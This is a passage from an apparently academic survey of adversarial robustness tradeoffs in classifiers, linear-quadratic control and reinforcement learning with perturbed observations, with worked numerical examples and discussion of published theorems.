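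In this example the added errors are concentrated away from the training samples, much as Lechner and colleagues expected. But the result depends on whether the robust function is more complicated than one that fits most of the data. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the correct output constant, so that a flat line was both accurate and robust, adversarial training had lower error than standard training at every sample size.

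In their next paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) give an exact condition for linear regression without noise. They consider three unknown weights $\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3$ and a learner that picks the smallest weights that fit its data. The one training sample reveals only $\theta_3$, so the learner sets the other two to zero. An extra sample with input $(1,1,0)$ and a correct output reveals the sum $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, which the learner splits equally between the two weights.

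Suppose the true values are $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$. The estimates move from 0 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5, which halves the error in the first weight and creates one in the second. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the mean squares of the first two inputs, the expected squared error changes from $\lambda_1$ to $(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)/4$. Correct extra data therefore does harm whenever $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$. For any number of weights, the reduction in error is

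$$v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs, $v$ is the part of the true weights that the extra data newly reveals, and $w$ is the part that stays unknown. The first term is never negative, but the second can be, and harm follows when it outweighs the first. It cannot do so if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the data determine every weight.

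The remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled inputs. It trains a standard model on the labelled data, uses that model to label a large set of further inputs, and then trains a new model adversarially on all the data. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the resulting model's standard error is no higher than the standard model's, and that its robust error equals its standard error.

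On CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled images recover only part of the standard accuracy lost to adversarial training. When the adversary could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised standard accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Self-training without an adversary reached 96.4% standard accuracy with the same extra images, 4.6 points higher. Adversarial training against rotations and shifts of the whole image raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% without extra images, so there was no loss to recover.

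A robot should be able to collect unlabelled data easily, because it can record scans all day without anyone choosing commands. But the standard controller would supply the missing commands, and some of them would be wrong. The theorem assumes a noiseless linear setting, so it offers little evidence about how much these mistakes would matter.

The two groups disagree about what happens as data grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped on handwritten digits when samples were few and hurt when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank with more data. On digits, their adversarially trained network had the lower error throughout, which they attributed to a better initialisation. The shrinking gap supports data shortage as the explanation for CIFAR-10 but does not prove it, since the gap was still about eight points on the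 full training set.

### Too few parameters

The estimate that smooth fitting takes about $nd$ parameters comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope a function has anywhere, which is the quantity that the braking example capped. Take $n$ independent samples with $d$ features each, a family of functions with $p$ parameters, and a noise level $\sigma^2$, the squared error that remains even for the best possible predictor. If a function $f$ in the family has a training error at least $\kappa$ below the noise level, then with high probability, up to logarithmic factors,

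$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof estimates how likely a function chosen in advance is to fit random labels of +1 and −1. Many high-dimensional distributions have a property called isoperimetry, which means that a function with slope at most $L$ takes nearly the same value at nearly all inputs. Such a function rarely outputs both +1 and −1, so its chance of fitting $n$ random labels is only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, or about $nd$ for a fixed slope limit.

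For the robot's steering network, $nd/p$ is about 4. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the network's slopes must be about $\sqrt{4} = 2$ times as steep as those of a network with $nd$ parameters. This may overstate the steepness required, because neighbouring laser beams mostly hit the same wall or leg, so the scans probably vary in far fewer than 541 independent ways. If that number is below about 133, and we use it as $d$, the network already has more than $nd$ parameters.

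For handwritten digits, Bubeck and Sellke similarly assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150 instead of 784, the number of pixels. The law then predicts that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative", partly because the law concerns training error, whereas the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images.

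The assumption about noise matters most for error patterns. The law limits only functions that fit the training data better than the best possible predictor, and so have memorised noise. A small, smooth network may still predict as well as any function can. Lechner infers that a network with fewer than $nd$ parameters must introduce errors somewhere in the data. Given the noise assumption, this holds at most for errors on noisy training labels, which need not be errors in use. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the extra parameters are also unnecessary if the designer stops training once the error reaches the noise level.

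Their law concerns regression, but the robot picks among commands, which is classification. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) extends the law to classifiers by replacing the slope with the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. A classifier with about $n$ parameters that fits the data too well must have a short average distance, and a long one again requires about $nd$ parameters. In experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, wider networks had longer distances.

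*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) extends the law to two-layer networks with weights of any size. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that three-layer networks can break the law when the size of their weights is not limited. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to samples that depend on earlier ones, such as successive scans. None of this work predicts which inputs a small network will get wrong.

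### A harder class

A difference in difficulty between two classes does predict how the errors are split between them. Suppose a controller uses one reading to choose between "stop" and "go", each of which is correct equally often. The reading is normally distributed, with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5 when "stop" is correct, and mean 1 and standard deviation 1 when "go" is correct. The controller chooses "go" if the reading exceeds a threshold. Standard training picks the threshold that gives the fewest errors. Adversarial training picks the one that gives the fewest errors when an adversary can shift each reading by up to 0.5.

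| Training | Threshold | Stop, nominal error | Go, nominal error | Stop, error under attack | Go, error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.17 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial | 0.12 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Without an adversary, the best threshold is where the two bell curves cross, at a height of about 0.20. The adversary shifts each curve 0.5 towards the other. At the old threshold, the narrow stop curve is then 0.64 high and the wide go curve is 0.32 high. Raising the threshold slightly from there prevents two errors on stop for each one it adds on go, so adversarial training raises it to 0.12, where the shifted curves cross.

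This example allows a fair comparison at equal average error, which the safety-domain theorem could not provide. Adversarial training raises the average nominal error from 8.5% to 10.1%. Standard training would reach the same average if both spreads were 8% wider, but its errors would be 5.7% on stop and 14.5% on go, both higher than before. Adversarial training instead lowers the error on stop, so the whole increase in the average comes from go. With equal spreads, both methods put the threshold at zero and make the same errors.

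The example is a one-dimensional case of a theorem in Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), *To be Robust or to be Fair*. For two equally common normal classes with different spreads and a linear classifier, they prove that adversarial training always raises the nominal error of the wider class and lowers that of the narrower one. (Their proof sketch also claims that the classifier's offset stays positive, which is false here, but the theorem needs only the direction in which it moves.)

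Their evidence from CIFAR-10 is less clear. The network's nominal errors on four of the ten classes were as follows.

| Class | Standard training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 3.1 |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 2.7 |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 1.8 |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 3.4 |

Cats and dogs account for most of the increase in error when it is measured in percentage points, and Xu and colleagues read this as confirmation of the theorem. But every class in the table got worse, whereas in the theorem the easier class improves, and the error on cars grew by the largest factor. Tripling every error rate would produce much the same pattern. For a robot, percentage points may still matter more than ratios, because a command that fails a third of the time is hard to use.

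### A rarer class

Unequal class frequencies also cause the bias, even when the spreads are equal. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proves that for normal classes of the same shape, adversarial training always widens the gap in nominal accuracy between a common class and a rare one. If both spreads in the stop/go example are 1 and stop is twice as common as go, the best threshold is $\ln 2 / (2\mu)$, where the class means are $-\mu$ and $\mu$. The adversary in effect reduces $\mu$ from 1 to 0.5, so the threshold doubles from 0.35 to 0.69. The error on go rises from 25.7% to 37.9%, and the error on stop falls from 8.9% to 4.5%. Recorded driving contains few emergencies, so adversarial training could increase errors on the commands that matter most.

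This result depends on the shape of the distribution. Hu and colleagues show that with Cauchy distributions, where extreme values are far more common, adversarial training can leave the gap unchanged or narrow it. In their experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training widened the gap more as the classes became more unequal. On CIFAR-10, it barely widened the gap once one class was five or ten times as common as the other, because the standard classifier already failed on nearly every image of the rare class.

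*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) derives that, for normally distributed classes of unequal frequency, adversarial training leaves the rare class less robust than standard training does. One class also loses robustness in the first stop/go example, where the classes are equally frequent. Under attack, adversarial training raises the error on go from 25.1% to 35.2%, though it lowers the average error from 25.3% to 23.0%.

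Since 2021, researchers have mostly looked for ways to reduce the gaps in robustness between classes. *GF-Score* (2026) reviews earlier methods, which include giving weak classes more weight, setting a separate attack strength for each class, and training on the worst class. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) changes the labels during training instead.

In the stop/go example, reweighting equalizes the two classes' errors under attack but removes the robustness gained from adversarial training. If each error on go counts double, adversarial training puts the threshold at −1/6, almost exactly where standard training put it, and both classes have an error of 25.2% under attack. With only one threshold to adjust, the classifier can gain robustness only by making more errors on go. A classifier with more features might avoid this tradeoff, since it could also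 change which features it uses.

Collecting more hard examples may not help either. Under the data model in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), adding them to adversarial training raises standard accuracy on new hard examples but lowers robust accuracy on those examples.

All these error rates would mean something different in a feedback loop, where the controller's decisions affect its next reading. If the stop/go controller wrongly stops the robot and nothing nearby moves, the next reading may be much the same, so the controller may stop again. An 18.9% error rate on go could therefore leave the robot stuck in almost a fifth of the situations where it should move, rather than making it hesitate almost a fifth of the time. A wrong "go" moves the robot and changes the reading, which gives the controller another chance to stop unless the robot has already hit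 something.

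## Exact results for linear control: stronger corrections and their cost

When the system is linear and the cost is quadratic, control theory can treat the feedback loop exactly. The designer knows the system and computes the best controller from equations, so neither scarce data nor a small network can cause errors. If a robust controller does worse than the ordinary one when no adversary is present, the difference comes from preparing for the adversary.

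### The ordinary controller

In linear-quadratic control, the state $x_t$ lists deviations from a target, such as an error in position and an error in speed. The controller issues a command $u_t$, and the state moves according to

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$$

where $A$ and $B$ are known matrices and $w_t$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$. Each step costs $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, a weighted sum of squared deviation and squared effort. The controller with the lowest average cost is linear, $u_t = -Kx_t$, and $K$ is its gain, the strength with which it corrects a deviation.

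The simplest example has one state variable, all coefficients equal to 1, and noise of variance 1. With gain $k$, the state follows $x_{t+1} = (1-k)x_t + w_t$. Its variance settles at $1/(k(2-k))$, so the average cost is

$$\frac{1+k^2}{k(2-k)}$$

The cost is lowest at $k = 0.618$, where it equals 1.618. A gain of 1 would cancel every deviation in a single step, but the extra effort would raise the cost to 2.

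### A game with a price on force

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds an adversarial disturbance $\delta_t$ to the random noise $w_t$, so that $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t + \delta_t$. The adversary knows the state and the noise up to the current step, but not future noise. Its budget $\varepsilon$ limits the average of $\|\delta_t\|^2$ over the run, so it can use larger disturbances at the steps where they do the most damage. The problem reduces to ordinary linear-quadratic control without the adversarial disturbance, and to $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ control without the noise. $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ control is designed only for the worst case and tends to be overly cautious.

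To solve the mixed problem, Lee and colleagues first replace the budget by a price. The adversary may push as hard as it likes but pays $\gamma^2$ per unit of squared force, and the two players minimise and maximise the average of

$$x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t - \gamma^2\|\delta_t\|^2$$

A high price means a weak adversary. The solution works backwards from the last step. In the one-variable game, suppose that a state $x$ costs $Px^2$ from the next step on, and let $z$ be the point where the state would land without a push. The adversary maximises $P(z+\delta)^2 - \gamma^2\delta^2$. If $P < \gamma^2$, its best push is

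$$\delta = \frac{P}{\gamma^2 - P}\,z$$

which carries the state further in the direction it is already off target. If $P > \gamma^2$, every increase in force pays for itself and the cost has no limit. The push raises the future cost of landing at $z$ from $Pz^2$ to $Mz^2$, with $M = P\gamma^2/(\gamma^2-P)$. The controller now minimises $u^2 + M(x+u)^2$, which gives the gain $k = M/(1+M)$. Since $M$ is larger than $P$, deviations have become more expensive relative to effort, and the controller corrects them harder.

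Repeating the calculation until $P$ stops changing solves a Riccati equation, and the same steps work with matrices. For a given budget $\varepsilon$, Lee and colleagues use bisection to find the right penalty $\gamma$ on the adversary's force. They guess $\gamma$, solve the equation, compute how much force the adversary would use on average, and lower $\gamma$ if this is below $\varepsilon$ or raise it if it is above. The resulting gain depends on the noise level, unlike the ordinary gain.

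In the one-variable game, the Riccati equation reduces to $k(1+k) = \gamma^2/(\gamma^2-1)$.

| Price $\gamma^2$ | Gain | State variance | Effort | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.171 | 0.447 | 1.618 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 1.062 | 0.611 | 1.673 |
| 2.5 | 0.884 | 1.014 | 0.793 | 1.806 |
| Limit at 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

The last three columns describe runs without an adversary. At $\gamma^2 = 4$, the controller keeps the state closer to the target than the ordinary one, but it uses 37% more effort and its total cost is 3.4% higher. It over-corrects compared with the best nominal controller, but its gain stays below 1, so it never overshoots the target. When $\gamma^2$ is below 2, no controller can keep the cost finite against the adversary.

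In return for the extra cost, the robust controller does better against an adversary. At $\gamma^2 = 4$, the adversary's squared force averages 0.76, slightly less than the noise variance. Against an adversary limited to that average, the ordinary controller's cost is 6.49 and the robust controller's is 6.16. At $\gamma^2 = 2.5$, the squared force averages 12, and the costs are 48.9 and 37.7, respectively.

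### Where the extra cost arises

The extra nominal cost has an exact breakdown by state. Lee and colleagues use a known identity for the gap between any stabilising controller and the best one. In the one-variable game it reads

$$(1+P_\star)\,(k-k_\star)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$$

where $k_\star = 0.618$ is the ordinary gain, $P_\star = 1.618$, and the variance is the one that gain $k$ produces. At $\gamma^2 = 4$, a single command issued at deviation $x$ therefore costs $0.0515\,x^2$ more than the best command would. This is zero at the target, 0.05 at a deviation of 1 and 0.21 at a deviation of 2. For any threshold on this loss, the bad commands are the ones issued beyond a certain distance from the target, which makes them a conditional error whose region can be predicted from the equations.

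A controller with a gain of 0.493 has the same nominal cost as the adversarially trained one, 1.673, but it corrects too little and lets the state variance rise to 1.345. Under the attack with squared force 0.76, its cost is 7.60, well above the ordinary controller's. Adversarial training instead produces the controller with stronger corrections, a bias that worse nominal performance alone would not produce.

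Minimising the expected exponential of the total cost, which gives very bad runs extra weight, also produces the same kind of controller. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses this equivalence to train a risk-averse controller as one player in a game.

### Which systems pay most

For a general linear system whose full state the controller observes, Lee and colleagues bound the extra nominal cost from above by a quantity of order

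$$\sigma_w^2\,\gamma^{-4}\,\nu^{-1}$$

Because of the factor $\gamma^{-4}$, weak adversaries add very little cost. In the one-variable game, the extra cost is 0.0070 at $\gamma^2 = 10$ and 0.0016 at $\gamma^2 = 20$, so doubling the penalty $\gamma^2$ cuts it to about a quarter.

The number $\nu$ measures controllability, the ability of the commands to move the state in every direction. It is the smallest singular value of the controllability gramian,

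$$W_\ell = \sum_{t=0}^{\ell} A^t BB^\top (A^t)^\top$$

and $1/\nu$ is the total squared effort needed to move the state by one unit in the hardest direction. Lee and colleagues test its role on a system with a position and a speed. The command changes the speed, and each step adds $\rho$ times the speed to the position. Over two steps, $\nu$ is 0.38 for $\rho = 1$ and 0.044 for $\rho = 0.3$, so the effort in the hardest direction rises from 2.6 to about 23. In their simulations with a budget of 0.1, the nominal cost of robustness grew steadily as they reduced $\rho$.

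The simulations are needed because an upper bound cannot show that poorly controllable systems actually lose more performance. The full bound also depends on many other properties of the system, and it holds only when the adversary is weak enough. In the one-variable game, this requires $\gamma^2$ to be at least about 6.2, which excludes both adversaries in the table.

A lower bound of order $\sigma_w^2\gamma^{-4}\eta^2$ shows that the cost is unavoidable for some systems, where $\eta$ measures how far disturbances can drive the system while the ordinary controller is running. The unavoidable cost is therefore large in systems where disturbances build up in some direction. In the one-variable game at $\gamma^2 = 10$, the lower bound is 0.0028 and the true value is 0.0070.

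Lee and colleagues also compared controllers on a linearised model of a Boeing 747's pitch and speed. The ordinary controller did best under purely random gusts, with the adversarially robust one close behind. When the average gust drifted slowly up and down, the robust controller did best, even though no adversary chose the gusts. It also did best against the worst-case disturbance it was designed for.

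### When the controller sees only part of the state

A controller without access to the full state has to estimate it from measurements. Observability is how strongly every part of the state affects those measurements, and its gramian has the same form as the one for controllability. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the upper bound on the extra estimation error grows as the smallest singular value of the observability gramian shrinks. In a one-variable test, the bound followed the trend of the true error but was several orders of magnitude too high.

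The two weaknesses combine in the position-and-speed system when the sensor measures only position. The speed then affects the readings only through $\rho$, so a small $\rho$ makes the speed hard to observe as well as making the position hard to move. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that the two effects compounded and the tradeoff became severe. Their theorems cover control with full observation and, separately, estimation without control, so the evidence for compounding comes only from simulation.

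They then balanced a pole on a cart using a camera that tracks one point on the pole. The lower the point, the less its position reveals about the pole's angle, and the more robustness raised the linearised system's nominal cost. But when they ran the controllers on the full nonlinear system with only slight random noise, the robust controller had a clearly lower cost than the ordinary one at all three heights they tried, with the largest advantage at the lowest point. They had computed both controllers from a linear approximation, whose errors act much like disturbances. Over-correction raises the cost only if the model used to compute the ordinary controller is accurate.

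### When alternating training becomes unstable

So far the designer has solved for the controller directly. The usual procedure in reinforcement learning is to improve the adversary while the controller stays fixed, then the controller while the adversary stays fixed, and repeat. This procedure was first used with adversarial forces on simulated robots. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) shows that it can fail even when the system is linear with one variable and the gradients are exact.

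Without control, the paper's linear system multiplies any deviation by 2.7 at each step. Training starts from a controller that reduces this factor to 0.63, which makes the system stable when there is no adversary. Training an adversary against this controller then destabilises the system. No best adversary exists for this controller, because applying more force always gains the adversary more than it loses through the penalty on force.

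Training can avoid that failure by starting from a controller that Zhang and colleagues call robustly stabilising, meaning that the cost stays finite and the system stays stable under the worst adversary at the given penalty. From such a controller, the adversary's training converged within 100 updates. But when they then trained the controller against this fixed adversary, the system became unstable again, even with steps of $10^{-10}$. This happened because the game's cost subtracts the adversary's penalty, which for this fixed adversary is 13.6 per unit of squared deviation, while the deviation itself adds only 1. The controller can therefore lower the measured cost without limit by allowing deviations to persist.

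The one-variable game with all coefficients 1 behaves similarly if the noise is left out and each player computes its best linear response to the other. At $\gamma^2 = 4$, alternating these responses from the ordinary gain of 0.618 gives 0.840, then 0.718, and converges to 0.758. At $\gamma^2 = 2.5$, a controller is robustly stabilising only if its gain lies between 0.816 and 1.073, so training cannot start from 0.618. From 0.85, the gain moves to 0.958 and then to 0.734, which is outside the range. It alternates around the solution at 0.884, and its distance from that solution roughly doubles each round. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) reports persistent oscillations in a related class of games when the only equilibrium is unstable under the learning rule.

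Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy with two nested loops. The inner loop trains the adversary to its best response, and the outer loop then updates the controller by one small step. They prove that if the first controller is robustly stabilising, every later one is too, and that the method converges to the equilibrium at a rate of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of outer steps. To find a suitable first controller, they start from any stabilising one and reduce its worst-case amplification of disturbances. From this starting point, even simply alternating single updates of the controller and the adversary converged on the system where training had failed before.

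Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, and that too strong an adversary can make the final policy less robust. A poor result from adversarial training may therefore come from a training run that never reached the equilibrium, unlike the over-correction in the table, which is a property of the equilibrium itself.

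### What does not carry over to neural networks

A linear controller applies the same gain everywhere, so its excess correction grows in proportion to the deviation. Unlike a neural network, it cannot have a transient error or correct too hard in one region and too weakly in another. The linear results therefore suggest whether a network will correct too strongly or too weakly, but they don't show where its errors will occur, such as near the edge of a safety domain.

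Whether adversarial training makes corrections stronger or weaker depends on what the adversary changes. In the one-variable game it pushes the system, whereas the 2021 claim about robots concerns false readings. A reading that is wrong by $\delta$ changes the command by $k\delta$, so a higher gain $k$ passes more of the error on to the motors. Training against false readings may therefore favour weaker corrections.

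The guarantees for training also depend on linearity. In the linear game, the worst push has a formula, and any pair of policies at which both gradients vanish is an equilibrium. Neither holds for neural networks in general. *MAGICS* (2024), which trains a neural controller against a neural disturbance player, proves convergence only from starting points close enough to an equilibrium. One referee for the NeurIPS conference (2020) objected that Zhang and colleagues' analysis assumes globally linear dynamics, which are rare in practice, and another that it covers only controllers that observe the full state. Zhang and colleagues' model lets the disturbance depend nonlinearly on the state, so it can represent the error of a linear approximation, but they leave truly nonlinear systems to future work.

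## Reinforcement learning with perturbed observations: robust policies and lower returns

An adversary can falsify the controller's readings instead of pushing the system. Policies trained by reinforcement learning to be robust to false readings often earn lower returns when the readings are accurate. There may be no policy for the task that is both robust and optimal, or one may exist and training may fail to find it.

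### A decision process with false readings

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formulated the problem as a state-adversarial decision process, as most later work does. (They are a different team from Zhang, Hu and Başar, who studied the linear game.) In each true state $s$, an adversary $\nu$ picks a false reading $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, such as all readings within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The policy chooses its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$, but the reward and the next state depend on $s$. The adversary considers only the current state and always gives the same false reading for that state.

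If the policy stays fixed, finding its strongest adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's actions are the readings it can show, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. One can therefore compute the policy's worst-case value by repeating the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_{\hat s\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

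Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge. Finding the best policy is much harder when every candidate faces its own strongest adversary. An optimal robust policy would do at least as well under that condition as any other policy, from every state.

### Three states and no optimal robust policy

Zhang and colleagues prove that such a policy need not exist, using an example with three states in a ring. In each state the policy can stay or move on to the next one. It earns 1 for moving on from state 1 and 1 for staying in state 2 or state 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100. The adversary may show any state as any other. (The transitions printed in the paper's appendix contradict its own values, which require this version.)

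| Policy | Worst case from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 90% | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 99% | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

The first policy is optimal when the readings are accurate, earning 100 from every state. The adversary reduces this to zero by showing state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The other policies do not depend on the readings, so their values are the same with and without the adversary.

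In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but that is not true here. Six of the eight deterministic policies stay at one reading and move on at another, so the adversary can cause the wrong action every time. The other two are "always stay", which earns nothing from state 1, and "always move on", which earns about a third of the maximum. Neither matches the coin toss from all three states.

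No random policy is optimal either. An optimal robust policy would have to do as well as "always stay" from states 2 and 3, so it would have to stay there with certainty whatever the adversary shows. It would also have to earn something from state 1, as the coin toss does, so it would need some chance of moving on at every reading. Otherwise the adversary would keep showing it a reading at which it stays. No policy can meet both conditions.

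The last two rows, which are not in the paper, show the tradeoff. Staying with probability 90% beats the coin toss from every state. Raising the probability to 99% helps in states 2 and 3 but hurts in state 1, so a designer has to decide which starting states matter more. A best policy does exist once the designer fixes how often each starting state occurs. If all three are equally likely, the best policy is "always stay", with an average of 66.7.

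So the theorem depends on a demanding definition of "optimal", but nominal performance falls even under a weaker one. The policy with the best worst-case average loses a third of the ordinary optimum's return of 100. It is always right in states 2 and 3 and always wrong in state 1, because when the readings become unreliable, it falls back on the action that is right most often. Adversarial training of classifiers increased the errors on rare classes for a similar reason.

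### How much a small change in behaviour can cost

Zhang and colleagues also bound the damage that an adversary can do to a given policy. Let $D_{TV}$ be the total variation distance between two action distributions, the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of actions. Then

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

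where $\tilde V_\pi$ is the value under the strongest adversary and

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

A policy that acts almost the same at every permitted reading therefore loses almost nothing. For the coin toss, the distance and the loss are both zero.

The constant is too large for the bound to work as a guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, but no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is informative only if false readings change the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. Its main use is to suggest training the policy with a penalty for changing its behaviour when the reading changes slightly.

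### When the best action never changes

The adversary in the three-state example is unusually powerful, since it can pass off any state as one that calls for a different action. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, start from the opposite case. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Their consistency assumption is that every reading $\hat s$ within $\varepsilon$ of the true state has the same best action:

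$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Under this assumption, a designer doesn't have to give up return for robustness. The ordinary optimal policy picks an action that is still best in the true state, whichever permitted reading it receives, so its worst-case value equals its nominal value. No policy has a higher nominal value, and no policy's worst-case value can exceed its own nominal value, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy.

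Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare. They prove that if $Q^*$ is continuous almost everywhere, every exception lies within $\varepsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best, or of a negligible set of discontinuities. From this they infer that the exceptions have a volume of order $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of state variables. They also attacked video game policies and found that the right action was the same for the altered picture as for the original.

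The estimate $\varepsilon^d$ is right only if the ties are isolated points. Usually a surface separates the states where one action is best from those where another is, and the exceptions form a band of width $2\varepsilon$ around it. One of the simulated robots below has 17 state variables. In a 17-dimensional unit cube with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and one flat boundary parallel to a face, the band fills 10% of the volume, whereas $\varepsilon^d$ is about $10^{-22}$.

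Even a thin band of states can matter, because a controller may visit those states often. A good controller for the person-following robot spends most of its time near the target distance of one metre, where the best command changes.

Taken literally, the assumption is very restrictive. If a continuous path of states connects two states with different best actions, the best action must change between some two states on the path that are less than $\varepsilon$ apart, and the assumption fails there. Video games may satisfy the assumption, because moving a ball by one pixel changes the brightness of some pixels by far more than a typical budget, so real screens lie further apart than the adversary can reach. A robot's states have no such gaps, because distances and speeds vary continuously.

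The problem is worse with continuous actions. The proofs assume a finite list of actions, but a motor command can take any value. In the one-variable linear system, the best command is $-kx$, so any false reading changes it, whatever the state. The loss may still be small, since a slightly wrong command reduces the return only slightly, but the proofs no longer guarantee that the two optimal policies agree exactly.

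In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned the assumption into a restriction on the adversary, which may show only readings within the budget that have the same best action as the true state. The theorem is then exact even near a boundary, because the adversary may not cross it. But real sensor noise can cross it, so the theorem does not cover states where a false reading would change which action appears best. Li and colleagues regard the difference from the original problem as negligible in complex tasks, for the same reasons as before.

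### Why an accurate Q-function can still be fragile

If the ordinary optimal policy is already robust, it is puzzling that standard training, which aims for that policy, produces such fragile ones. Li and colleagues trace the fragility to how training measures error. Q-learning fits a function $Q(s,a)$ and then picks the action with the highest value. It reduces the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of

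$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

and in practice it reduces the average gap over sampled states. A small average still allows large errors in very small regions.

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the right action is worth 1 more than the wrong one in every state. The learned function is exact except in ten spikes at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Each spike is 0.0001 wide, and there the function overrates the wrong action by 1.1. The average error for that action is only 0.0011, and the policy errs in 0.1% of states. But every state lies within 0.05 of a spike, so an adversary that can shift the observed state by up to 0.05 can make the policy choose wrongly everywhere.

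Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct a decision process in which, for any finite $p$, a function can be arbitrarily close to $Q^*$ in the $L^p$ norm (an average of the error raised to the power $p$) and still have an adversarial reading near almost every state. Bounding the $L^\infty$ norm (the largest error anywhere) rules out the spikes. In the example, if every value is off by less than 0.5, the wrong action can never have a higher value than the right one. With such a bound, the only vulnerable states in their process lie in a band of width about $2\varepsilon$ around the point where the best action changes.

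The spikes are transient errors in the wider sense used in Lechner's thesis. Here standard training can leave them and training for robustness should remove them, whereas Lechner and colleagues expected in their 2021 paper that adversarial training would cause them. The theorem shows only that a small average error does not rule out the spikes, not that Q-learning produces them.

The remedy is to minimize the largest Bellman error rather than the average. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so Li and colleagues train on an approximation. They also define an operator whose fixed point is $Q^*$ under the consistency assumption, but it is not a contraction, so applying it repeatedly is not guaranteed to converge to $Q^*$. In 2025 Li and colleagues extended the argument to methods that adjust the policy directly, where the corresponding quantity is the largest difference,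 over all states, between two action distributions.

### How training against the strongest adversary gets stuck

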